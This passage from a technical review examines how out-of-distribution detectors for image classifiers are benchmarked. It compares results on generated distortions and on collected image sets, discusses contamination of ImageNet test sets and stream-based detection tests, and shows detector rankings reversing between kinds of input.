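They then compared AUROC with ΔmAP for the 24 image-quality distortions at five levels, which gives 120 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.85, so distortions that are easier to detect also tend to be more harmful. The linear correlation was only 0.41. A likely reason is that AUROC levels off near 100% while the damage continues to grow. For JPEG compression, AUROC is already 99.6% at level 1, so it can barely rise at higher levels. The 120 pairs are also not fully independent, because each distortion contributes five and both quantities tend to rise with the level.

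### The noisy digits in the Monitizer experiment

In one experiment with a network trained on MNIST digits, Azeem and colleagues tuned four detectors to catch CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of clean digits. They then ran the detectors on other kinds of input. The table shows the percentage of images each detector flagged. The first column is the false alarm rate, calculated from the reported accuracy on ID data.

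| Detector | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Blur | Higher contrast | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Energy | 3.3 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 62.8 |
| Gaussian | 28.9 | 28.6 | 20.1 | 43.1 | 76.0 |
| ODIN | 16.9 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 13.1 |

The detection rates for noise are meaningful only in comparison with the false alarm rates. The Gaussian monitor flags the largest share of noisy digits, 28.6%, but it also flags 28.9% of clean ones. The box monitor's two rates differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. If each set contains 10,000 images, like the MNIST test data, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 9% is 1.96 · √(0.09 · 0.91 / 10,000), or about 0.6 points, so that difference could easily be chance. ODIN's rate is 2.2 points higher on noisy digits than on clean ones, which is more than the margin of error but of little practical use. These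 three detectors barely distinguish noisy digits from clean ones. The fourth, Energy, does somewhat better, flagging noisy digits more than twice as often as clean ones, but it still misses 92% of the noisy digits.

In this experiment, the Gaussian monitor has the highest detection rate in every OOD class, and Azeem and colleagues write that it excels across all of them. For blur, however, it flags fewer distorted digits than clean ones, so its lead there comes entirely from its high flagging rate on inputs in general.

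The results for noise could mean that the detectors are bad at detecting noise, or that the noise was so weak that there was little to detect. Azeem and colleagues report neither the noise strength nor the classifier's accuracy on the noisy digits, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The box monitor flagged 9.3% of the noisy digits, which would be unremarkable if the classifier misclassified only 5% of them. If it misclassified 60%, at least 50.7% of the noisy digits would have been both misclassified and unflagged.

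In other results from the same authors, Energy flagged 62.8% of the FGSM images, so it can react to altered digits, although FGSM targets the network's weak points and random noise doesn't. In their separate comparison, GradNorm reached an AUROC of 89% on digits with Gaussian noise. If the noise was equally strong in both experiments, it clearly affected the network, so weak noise can't be the whole explanation. But the classifier may still have labeled most of the noisy digits correctly.

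The tuning may also have contributed, because the detectors' settings were chosen by random search to catch photographs, not noise. When Azeem and colleagues tuned the detectors to catch Japanese characters instead, the energy detector overtook the Gaussian monitor on noisy digits.

Detectors can also miss strong distortions. Inverting the colours is about as large a change as an MNIST image allows, yet the box monitor, energy and ODIN flagged none of the inverted digits, while the Gaussian monitor flagged all of them. Brightening, by contrast, is probably a weak distortion on MNIST, because most pixels of a digit are already close to 0 or 1. Multiplying by 3 and clipping leaves black pixels black and white pixels white, so only the grey edges of the strokes change. Energy flagged fewer brightened digits (2.3%) than clean ones. A factor that ruins many CIFAR-10 photographs may do almost nothing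 to a digit, so a strength that works for one dataset can't simply be reused for another.

The missing information should be recoverable. Users can set the noise parameters, and according to Monitizer's *Developer Manual*, the tool keeps details of the applied distortions in separate specification files. Someone could rerun the test at several strengths and record the classifier's accuracy at each one.

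### One image or a stream

How strong a distortion must be also depends on how many images the detector can use before it raises an alarm. Kuang and Xia study a test that checks a stream of images for a change in the stream as a whole. A faint haze that is undetectable in one frame can become easy to detect over several hundred.

The test starts with a fixed sample of n clean images. Each image gets a suspicion score, which in their experiment is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, a measure of how undecided the network is. The test then ranks every new image among the n clean ones. With 20 clean images there are 21 possible ranks, and if nothing has changed, each is equally likely for the first new image. Later images need a correction because the test keeps reusing the same clean sample. Kuang and Xia show that, without a change, the probability that image t gets rank j is

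(1 + N_j) / (n + t),

where N_j counts how many earlier images in the stream got rank j.

The test works like a bet against these probabilities. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each image by 1 + λZ, where Z measures how far the rank is above or below its expected value and λ is a stake adjusted using past images. If nothing has changed, the wealth is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Raising the alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the stream runs.

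On CIFAR-10-C at level 5, the test reached an 80% detection probability after 28 images with a clean sample of 20, 23 images with a clean sample of 30, and 20 images with a clean sample of 50. These figures pool all 15 corruptions. Kuang and Xia also tested levels 1 to 4 and plotted detection against the number of images for each level.

Their theory explains how weaker distortions slow the test down. The relevant quantity is

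Δ = P(Y ≤ X) − ½,

where Y is the score of a clean image and X the score of a corrupted one. P(Y ≤ X) is the AUROC, so Δ is simply the AUROC minus 50%. The number of images that guarantees detection grows roughly with 1/Δ². A corruption with an AUROC of 75% has a Δ of 0.25, and one with an AUROC of 55% has a Δ of 0.05, five times smaller. The guarantee for the weaker corruption needs about 25 times as many images, plus a small logarithmic correction. It also needs a larger clean sample. With a sample of fixed size, there are shifts that no test with this kind of general false alarm guarantee can detect with certainty, even in an endless stream.

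An AUROC of 55% is nearly useless for judging one photograph, but a slightly blurred camera produces thousands of photographs, and the test can combine the evidence from all of them. This suits the accuracy criterion well, because that criterion also applies to sets of images. The test can't replace a detector for single images, because one ruined frame among clean ones would hardly change the test's wealth. In the experiment, every image in the stream was corrupt.

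Kuang and Xia also show that scores can change even when the AUROC is 50%. If a change makes some scores much higher and others much lower, the two effects cancel in Δ. In simulations of such symmetric changes, the ranking test above detected almost none of them within 1,000 observations. A variant that bets on unusually extreme ranks in either direction detected nearly all of them.

### Plotting detection against strength

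A tester who reports only one distortion strength has to justify that choice. With generated inputs, the tester can easily distort the same images at many strengths and plot the detection rate against strength. At strength zero the inputs are clean ID images, so the curve starts at the false alarm rate. For the box monitor on noisy digits, it would start at 9.1% and pass through 9.3% at whatever strength Azeem and colleagues used. The rest of the curve would show whether the monitor flags more images as the noise gets stronger.

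The results from Becker and colleagues illustrate how much a single level can hide. They mixed the ImageNet-C types so that each photograph kept the same corruption at every level, and compared their detector with many others. Four of the AUROC series are:

| Detector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold (their method) | 88.6% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 95.3% | 97.1% |
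| Mahalanobis distance | 62.9% | 68.1% | 70.3% | 73.8% | 74.6% |
| Confidence of the object-locating network | 52.9% | 56.9% | 61.5% | 69.7% | 77.7% |
| Normalizing flow (a density model of the features) | 49.9% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

Mahalanobis distance beats confidence by ten points at level 1 but trails it by three at level 5, so the level tested can determine which of the two a paper recommends. The two scores come from different networks, however, so the differences may not be due to the scores alone. The normalizing flow looks useless at levels 1 and 2 but improves at higher levels. The degradation manifold leads at every level, but it had an advantage because its training included artificial distortions, even if not the same ones.

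Averaging over corruptions can hide as much as reporting only one level. The 88.6% average at level 1 combines Gaussian noise, which the detector separates almost perfectly, with brightness and spatter, both at about 55%. Plotting a separate curve for each distortion avoids this and also shows where a stronger distortion isn't easier to detect. For one contrast distortion in the image-quality collection, the AUROC rose to 84% at level 4 and fell to 57% at level 5.

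The classifier's accuracy belongs on the same plot as the detection rate. If the detector flags few images while accuracy is still close to its clean value, few images needed flagging. If it still flags few after accuracy has collapsed, it is missing dangerous inputs. If detection rises well before accuracy falls, the detector rejects many images that the network could have handled. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the detection rate alone, which is the problem with the noisy digits.

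Accuracy can also replace the severity level on the horizontal axis. A tester could compare blur and noise at the settings where each lowers the network's accuracy by ten points, rather than at "level 3" of each. The two distortions would then be equally harmful to that network, but someone with a different network would have to measure the settings again.

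## Which images in a collected set are really out of distribution?

The tester has to check whether an image borrowed from another dataset shows something the network already has a class for, since the image has no distortion strength to go by. Monitizer, for example, leaves a truck picture, apparently a road sign, out of its OOD sets for CIFAR-10. A network that answers "truck" is right, and so is a detector that accepts the picture, but a benchmark that listed the picture as OOD would count that acceptance as a miss.

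This is probably one reason why Azeem and colleagues leave the choice of collected images to a person. A road sign's label gives only the type of sign, so only someone who looks at the picture will notice the truck. According to Monitizer's list of benchmarks, the developers hand-selected the road signs and CIFAR-100 images for CIFAR-10, but the list doesn't mention hand-selection for the textures. Skipping that check would probably be fairly safe with only ten classes to avoid, but not with 1,000.

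### Known objects in ImageNet test sets

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) audits twelve test sets that researchers had used as OOD data for ImageNet-1K. It counts an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, even in the background. The audit covers 400 random images per set and excludes unclear cases, which make up at most 6.7% of a sample.

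| Test set | Where the images come from | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | photographs of scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | an earlier ImageNet edition | 26.9% |
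| Textures (DTD) | photographs of patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| Textures without four overlapping classes | photographs of patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | the OpenImages collection | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | photographs of plant species | 2.5% |

ImageNet-1K is drawn from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. The margin of error is at most about five points, so sampling error can't explain the high figures.

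Some of the overlap is in the class names. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has "hay", and the fungi in Species largely coincide with the ImageNet class "mushroom". Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. Incidental contamination comes from other things in the picture, as when a photograph of a table knife also shows a plate, or the stripes in a "striped" texture belong to a zebra. Comparing class names can't reveal these cases. When other researchers removed four textures with matching ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", the share of texture images showing known objects fell only from 25.6% to 20.0%.

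The way ImageNet-O was built can also favor images that are not really out of distribution. To make the test hard, images were chosen to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, and an image can get high confidence because it contains an object from a class the network was trained on.

One of the audited pictures shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet-1K has a class for oranges but none for the bat, so under the strict definition Bitterwolf and colleagues count the picture as ID. A user who wants the network to name the main subject might prefer the detector to flag it, so pictures where the ID object is incidental are more debatable than the hayfields.

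### What contamination does to the scores

Suppose a detector separates known from unknown objects perfectly, and its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. If the 59.5% of Places images that contain known objects score like other ID images, the detector will accept 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%, of the set. On the benchmark, it would be scored as missing more than half of the OOD inputs. Its AUROC would be 1 − 0.595/2, or about 70%, because it would rank a mislabelled image as more normal than an ID image half the time.

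These errors can even improve a weaker network's score. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a vision transformer with the older ResNet-50 on the flying fox image. The transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which the benchmark counted as a miss. ResNet-50 misclassified the image as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector flagged it as out of distribution, which the benchmark counted as a success.

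They then measured the share of supposed OOD images that two detectors on a vision transformer accepted, before and after removing images with known objects:

| Detector | Places, all | Places, cleaned | Species, all | Species, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.5% | 39.9% | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.3% | 32.0% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

The two detectors look about equal on the full Places set, but Mahalanobis distance leads by eight points on the cleaned images. That lead is somewhat uncertain, because only about 150 of the 400 Places images remained after cleaning, and each rate has a margin of error of seven or eight points. The drop on Species is too large to be explained by sampling error. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector apparently missed contained an object from a known class.

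Contamination probably doesn't explain every bad result, though. Huang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 42% for the Mahalanobis detector on iNaturalist species, and the usual iNaturalist subset is the least contaminated in the audit.

### Cleaning by image and by class

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a new test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and most of the others are food, scenes or household objects. The researchers inspected every image themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. Because nobody can remember all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each image. They removed an image if an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible, if they couldn't tell whether one was, or if the supposed subject was missing, as in a photograph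 of animal tracks.

Many decisions required research. ImageNet's "orangutan" class carries the Latin name of the Bornean species, but its other keywords fit any orangutan, so a Sumatran one can't count as OOD. A northern elephant seal can, because ImageNet's "sea lion" class doesn't include it. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that software could do this work, since a program that reliably found the known objects would already be the kind of detector that the test is meant to challenge. The transformer they used to help reviewers carries a small risk of this kind, because reviewers may more easily notice the objects it detected.

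Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, cleaned their data mostly by removing whole classes. They started from ImageNet-21K and removed every class that is the same as, broader than or narrower than an ImageNet-1K class, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy of labels is unreliable there. For example, it doesn't list "herbivore" as a broader term for "cattle", although pictures of herbivores show cattle.

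A third rule is to exclude classes that may fall within a broader category the network has learned. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles might be separating animals from vehicles, in which case a cat arguably belongs to a known category. Yang and colleagues excluded such ambiguous classes. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart by eye, which ruled out pairs such as violin and viola, and six hours removing mislabelled images.

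ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. One person looking at all of them in those six hours would have had 0.7 seconds per image, so some plates and zebras may well remain. NINCO is smaller but more carefully checked. The two sets cover very different subjects, since ImageNet-OOD excludes the plants and animals that make up much of NINCO.

Researchers still use the older sets alongside newer ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as manually checked. It also presents ImageNet-O as a valuable benchmark, even though Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in a fifth of the images they sampled from it.

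### Succeeding on the wrong cue

Even a clean set can give misleading results, because photographs from another dataset differ from the ID images not only in their objects but often also in resolution, colour, framing and compression. If all the unknown objects were photographed with one camera and all the known ones with another, a detector can get a high AUROC by distinguishing the cameras. Semantic shift and covariate shift occur together in such a test, so we can't tell which one the detector responded to.

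Yang and colleagues designed ImageNet-OOD to reduce this problem. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, which shares a collection process with ImageNet-1K, so they should differ from ImageNet-1K photographs mainly in what they show. On OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, several newer detectors clearly beat the baseline, maximum softmax probability. Averaged over 13 networks, the AUROC was 84.6% for the baseline, 87.6% for energy, and 90.1% for ASH-B, which removes part of the network's activations. On ImageNet-OOD, the same three scored 79.8%, 79.9% and 79.5%, and none of the nine detectors tested beat the baseline by more than 0.9 points.

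This fits the idea that the newer detectors had been picking up differences in source, but doesn't prove it. The two sets also contain different objects, and the gains might have shrunk only because the objects in ImageNet-OOD are harder. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of source more directly.

In one experiment, sketches of ImageNet-1K objects counted as ID, since their labels are still valid, and photographs from ImageNet-OOD counted as OOD. Every detector had an AUROC below 50%, the level expected by chance. Energy had an AUROC of 39.9%, so in about 60% of pairs it gave the sketch of a known object a higher OOD score than the photograph of an unknown one. Mahalanobis distance did so in 69% of pairs. Maximum softmax probability came closest to chance, with an AUROC of 46.4%.

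A sketch is a drastic change, but smaller changes can also affect detector scores. Yang and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich that every detector they compared scored as more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, and zoomed in a little. The network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. The softmax baseline scored the zoomed picture as more normal than 95% of the OOD images, but the figure was 84% for energy and only about 61% for two newer detectors, ViM and ReAct. This single example doesn't show how common the effect is.

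Their most revealing check used networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so a detector using one should score about 50%, which is chance. Detectors did score about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to score lower on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of known objects. Differences in the pixels or colours were enough to separate ImageNet-R from ImageNet without any training. A tester could run the same check on any collected set before relying on it.

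### Grading both shifts

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, doubt that there is a yes-or-no answer to whether an image is out of distribution. They compare the question to the ancient puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They also object that manual filtering is laborious and depends on who does it. Their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), grades each image separately for semantic shift and covariate shift.

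The grades rely on CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and a matching text similar feature vectors. Long and colleagues look for a matrix W that rotates a CLIP vector f so that the first half of f · W describes the subject and the second half describes the appearance. They learn W from text, where it is easy to change the subject or the appearance alone. For example, given "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", training adjusts W to place the two dog texts closer together in the first half and the two photo texts closer together in the second. Since CLIP aligns texts with images, the same W can also split a picture's vector.

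An image's semantic shift is its distance from the ImageNet-1K images in the first half of the vector, and its covariate shift is the distance in the second half:

D_sem(x) = min over ID images z of dist(x_sem, z_sem), and likewise for D_cov.

In practice, Long and colleagues use the tenth-nearest ID image instead of the nearest, to reduce noise. They sorted 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift, giving 64 subsets.

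The separation works fairly well but not perfectly. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet-1K test images correctly with the semantic half alone, compared with 70.1% with the whole vector. With the covariate half alone, it classified 7.3% correctly, where guessing would give 0.1%, so that half still contains some information about the subject.

The two shifts tend to occur together in ordinary data. Of the 43,793 images with the highest covariate shift (the strangest styles), 38,703 (88%) also have the highest semantic shift (the strangest subjects). Some combinations of the two shifts have so few images that Long and colleagues couldn't test them.

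They made a synthetic companion set, Syn-IS, to fill these gaps. The image generator SDXL-Turbo produced images of objects from the ImageNet-21K labels in 51 styles, from realistic photography to papercut, with 5,000 images per subset. The set includes familiar subjects in unusual styles and unfamiliar subjects in familiar styles.

For each detector, Long and colleagues report the size of the change in AUROC, in points per level of shift, and a separate correlation that gives its direction. The table combines the two for five of the eight detectors, all on a ResNet-50. RankFeat removes the dominant component of the network's features before computing the logits.

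| Detector | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, Syn-IS | Covariate, Syn-IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

In tests, most detectors improved a lot as the subject of the image became less familiar. On ImageNet-21K, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest semantic level (the most familiar subjects) to the highest (the least familiar). The same detector can therefore score very differently on a set of borderline subjects than on a set of clearly unfamiliar ones.

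They also conclude that GradNorm and RankFeat rely less on the subject. Results on the synthetic images support this for RankFeat but not for GradNorm, whose semantic slope on Syn-IS is 2.9, slightly above that of the softmax baseline. Only the ImageNet-21K results support the claim about GradNorm.

The third finding is that, on ImageNet-21K, more extreme styles make OOD images slightly harder to detect for nearly every detector, perhaps because the unusual appearance interferes with recognising the subject. On Syn-IS, many detectors improve as the style becomes more extreme, with Mahalanobis distance gaining 2.9 points per level. Long and colleagues suggest that a papercut look is so striking that detectors treat the style itself as OOD.

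Syn-IS has its own confound. Most detectors do better on it than on ImageNet-21K when the semantic shift is small, and Long and colleagues suspect that the detectors respond to traces left by the image generator. GradNorm does worse on Syn-IS, possibly because synthetic images tend to contain a single object, which makes the softmax output less even.

Long and colleagues call semantic shift the primary factor, but Yang and colleagues found newer detectors more sensitive to covariate shift. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the ImageNet-21K photographs mostly resemble ImageNet-1K in style and so have little covariate shift, while sketches and toys have plenty. The "levels" of semantic and covariate shift also have no common unit, so comparing the two slopes doesn't show which shift matters more.

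### Near and far sets

Researchers often sort collected sets into near OOD and far OOD. For a network trained on MNIST digits, the Japanese characters in KMNIST are near, because they are also small greyscale drawings of written symbols. CIFAR-10 photographs and DTD textures are far. Photographs of house numbers don't fit on a single scale, because they show the same digits as MNIST but look very different.

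Near sets are usually harder, but not always. In the MNIST experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, maximum softmax probability did about as well on handwritten characters as on photographs. The pattern is clearer within NINCO, where the best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals and 84% of the donuts as in-distribution. The network tends to confuse the seals with sea lions and the donuts with bagels. The seals can still be recognized, since a transformer trained on the larger set of ImageNet-21K classes correctly labeled 92% of them as fur seals.

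*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2023) argues that the field has relied too much on far sets. Of the 63 papers it surveys from 2015 to 2021, 34 used house numbers as OOD data and 11 used the scene photographs of Places365. A program that tags pictures on social media will rarely mistake a house number for a beach, but it will constantly meet pictures that only partly fit its classes. Detecting house numbers is weak evidence that a detector can handle those pictures.

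Recalcati and colleagues tested this with a network trained on Places365, using ImageNet as the source of OOD images. Removing classes with the same name in both datasets eliminated only 32 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Images of the class "alp" remained, for example, and the network labelled them "mountain", which is an acceptable answer. The researchers then reviewed the ImageNet classes by hand and decided that 356 of them should count as ID, either because Places365 has the class or because the object typically appears in one of its scenes. They used these decisions to build a test set called FACETS. It includes ImageNet images as both ID and OOD examples, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising that a picture comes from ImageNet.

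| OOD test for the Places365 network | Maximum softmax probability | Largest logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet without the 32 shared classes | 64.4% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| FACETS, stricter version | 69.6% | 75.9% | 67.5% |

OODL trains a separate classifier on the network's features. Of the three detectors, it has the highest AUROC on house numbers and the lowest on FACETS, so a tester who used only the far set would have picked the worst detector for the harder task. All three lose more than 20 points between the first row and the last.

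However, the ranking on FACETS depends on the hand-made labels, and Recalcati and colleagues suspect that some of these are biased towards the network's mistakes. The network assigns most dogs and other pets to "veterinarian's office" or "kennel" instead of a house or garden, which may mean that the background has too little influence on its answer. If the benchmark also counts dogs as ID because they belong in such a scene, a detector that relies on the network's confidence is scored as correct for accepting images that the network has misclassified.

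## Does a detector that does well on one kind do well on the other?

On the network for scene photographs, OODL came first on house numbers and last on FACETS, although both tests used collected images. Detectors can also change places between generated and collected inputs. The comparison by Azeem and colleagues contains a clear example. It gives AUROCs for 19 detectors on one fully connected network that sorts MNIST digits, and these are the results for GradNorm and energy:

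| Test inputs | GradNorm | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 89% | 65% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76% | 59% |
| Blur | 88% | 64% |
| Rotation | 79% | 61% |
| Brightening | 27% | 43% |
| Higher contrast | 20% | 41% |
| Colour inversion | 0% | 21% |
| **Average of the seven distortions** | **54%** | **51%** |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 84% | 82% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 63% | 91% |
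| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 60% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0% | 75% |
| **Average of the four collected sets** | **52%** | **82%** |

GradNorm is slightly ahead on the distortions but 30 points behind on the collected sets. Someone who tested only with distortions might pick GradNorm, which scores almost every CIFAR-10 photograph as more normal than a digit.

However, GradNorm's small lead depends on which distortions Monitizer includes. It beats energy by 17 to 24 points on noise, blur and rotation, and loses by 16 to 21 points on the other three. Without blur and rotation, GradNorm would average 42% and energy 46%, and energy would lead on both kinds.

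GradNorm's AUROC also varies much more within each kind than its average does between the two kinds. It ranges from 0% to 89% on distorted digits and from 0% to 84% on collected images. Brightness probably causes the 0% on inverted digits, but it can't explain all of the variation, because house numbers are bright too and GradNorm reaches 63% on them.

### Flaws in the MNIST table

Taken as printed, the full table suggests that detectors that do well on the distortions also tend to do well on the collected sets. Ranking all 19 detectors by their average on each kind gives two similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). GradNorm and energy are an exception to this pattern.

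But some of the scores probably have the wrong sign. Energy and the largest logit give nearly mirror-image AUROCs, although with ten classes and T = 1, negative energy can exceed the largest logit by only a little:

max f ≤ log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) ≤ max f + log 10.

The gap is at most 2.3, so the two scores should rank inputs in much the same way.

Six other detectors, including the Gaussian monitor, also score below 50% on all four collected sets. One of the six uses entropy, which is usually high when the maximum softmax probability is low. The AUROCs of the entropy detector and the maximum softmax probability detector add up to between 98% and 104%.

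If all seven signs are wrong, the corrected rank correlation is 0.78, which is still high. Most of that agreement comes from colour inversion, where the AUROCs range from 0% to 100%. Without inversion, the correlation is about zero. Seventeen of the 19 detectors average between 53% and 59% on the remaining distortions, so they can hardly be ranked. The distortions may have been too weak to separate good detectors from bad ones.

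The two detectors at the top of the table are unreliable for a different reason. Both use Mahalanobis distance, and their scores depend on the type of processor they run on. On a graphics processor, one of them, MDS, has an AUROC of 98% on Japanese characters and 100% on inverted digits. On an ordinary processor, it gets 53% and 12%. Azeem and colleagues trace this to rounding differences of about one part in a million, which a standard function for estimating the covariance matrix can turn into differences as large as 10,000. This is probably because some neurons barely vary on the training digits, so dividing by their variance magnifies tiny errors.

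The experiment uses one small network and doesn't show how much the AUROCs vary between training runs. It shows that the ranking of two detectors can reverse from one kind of input to the other, but not how often this happens.

### Why a detector can catch noise but miss a new object

Softmax confidence is low near a decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. Noise that breaks up the strokes of a "7" can push the image towards the boundary with "1", which lowers the confidence. A new object can land far from every boundary if it has strong versions of the features the network uses for some class. The network then gives a confident wrong answer, and the detector accepts the input.

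Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training data, without using the decision boundary. They can catch an object that is far from all the training data even if the network is confident about it, but they can miss a small change that moves an image across a boundary.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, built a two-dimensional toy example of each failure. In one, the OOD points lie far from the boundary and all ID points. Softmax confidence gets an AUROC of 0%, and the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray ID points. Softmax confidence gets 100%, and distance gets 32.5%. Both methods classify the ID points perfectly in both examples, so a developer couldn't have predicted the failures from accuracy on ID data.

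The direction of a change matters as well as its size. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) trained a small network to compute y = x₂ − x₁ from inputs centred on zero, then moved the inputs by a distance of 10 in various directions. Adding 7.07 to both inputs leaves y unchanged. Subtracting 7.07 from x₁ and adding 7.07 to x₂ moves the inputs the same distance but raises y by 14.1. A detector based on the inputs' likelihood under the training distribution treats the two moves alike, because both lower the average log-likelihood by 50. A detector that uses only the correct output y cannot detect the first move.

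Their own detector, TASTE, combines both sources of information. For a network output f, a training density p and a test density q, it estimates

S = −E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))].

The gradient ∇f(x) shows how strongly the output responds to each input value, and ∇log(q(x)/p(x)) gives the direction in which the data have moved. If the two are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the shift goes undetected, however large it is. On MNIST, moving digits sideways barely affected the classifier's accuracy or the TASTE score, while rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the score.

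By the same reasoning, a detector can miss a new object that differs from the known classes mainly in features the network ignores. If a network tells cats from dogs by their ears, its detector might miss a fox. Noise can cause problems without resembling any object, because it can alter the ears as well as the background.

The choice of layers a detector uses also matters. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, applied Mahalanobis distance to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Using only the last layer, they got an AUROC of 97.4% on new classes and 83.3% on corrupted images. Averaging the distance over all layers gave 89.2% and 95.6%, so the detector now did better on corrupted images. Later layers probably discard fine pixel detail that helps to recognise noise but not to name an object. This can't fully explain the result, though, because the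 first block of layers alone reached only 31.5% on corrupted images.

### Three monitors and four monitors

Ferreira and colleagues compared three monitors (the box monitor, ODIN and ALOOC) on their 79 test sets, all with the same small type of network, LeNet. ALOOC learns to reconstruct images of each known class and flags those it reconstructs badly. The researchers chose all settings using only ID data.

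They scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which summarises all four outcomes at a fixed threshold:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP counts flagged OOD images, TN accepted ID images, FP false alarms and FN missed OOD images. A perfect monitor scores 1, a random one about 0, and one that is always wrong −1. These are some of the results:

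| ID data | OOD images | ALOOC | Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | Belgian road signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German road signs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| German road signs | the same signs in heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German road signs | the same signs in heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | German road signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
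| CIFAR-10 | the same photographs in heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photographs in heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

ALOOC is excellent on road signs in artificial snow but close to useless on both collected sets for the same network. It is also worse than chance in artificial fog, so its success in snow doesn't carry over even to another kind of bad weather.

Ferreira and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three monitors across the benchmark. This result provides little evidence about collected inputs, because only three of the 79 sets are collected. The monitors may also still behave differently from one another, since large wins on some sets can cancel out large losses on others in such a test.

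The paper's detection and false alarm rates may be mislabelled. ODIN's detection rate is 19% on every altered CIFAR-10 set shown, while its false alarm rate varies between 8% and 32%. The false alarm rate should be the constant one, because the clean images should be the same each time and only the altered ones change. MCC is safer to use here, because swapping the names of the two classes throughout doesn't affect it.

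All three monitors were also weak overall. On clean road signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, and cancelling its answers whenever a monitor raised an alarm reduced this to between 0.50 and 0.64. A ranking of monitors this weak may not hold for better ones.

Tajwar and colleagues used only collected inputs, so their results are a useful baseline. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and formed 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, leaving out pairs with overlapping classes. They compared maximum softmax probability, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and their own distance-based method. No method beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance came closest, beating softmax on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12.

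When they trained on a tenth of the ID data, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on just 3 of the 16 pairs. They attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. So the ranking of two detectors can change even when the OOD images stay the same. A reversal between noise and photographs is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds differ, unless such reversals are more common than reversals within a single kind.

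### New classes and corruptions on ImageNet

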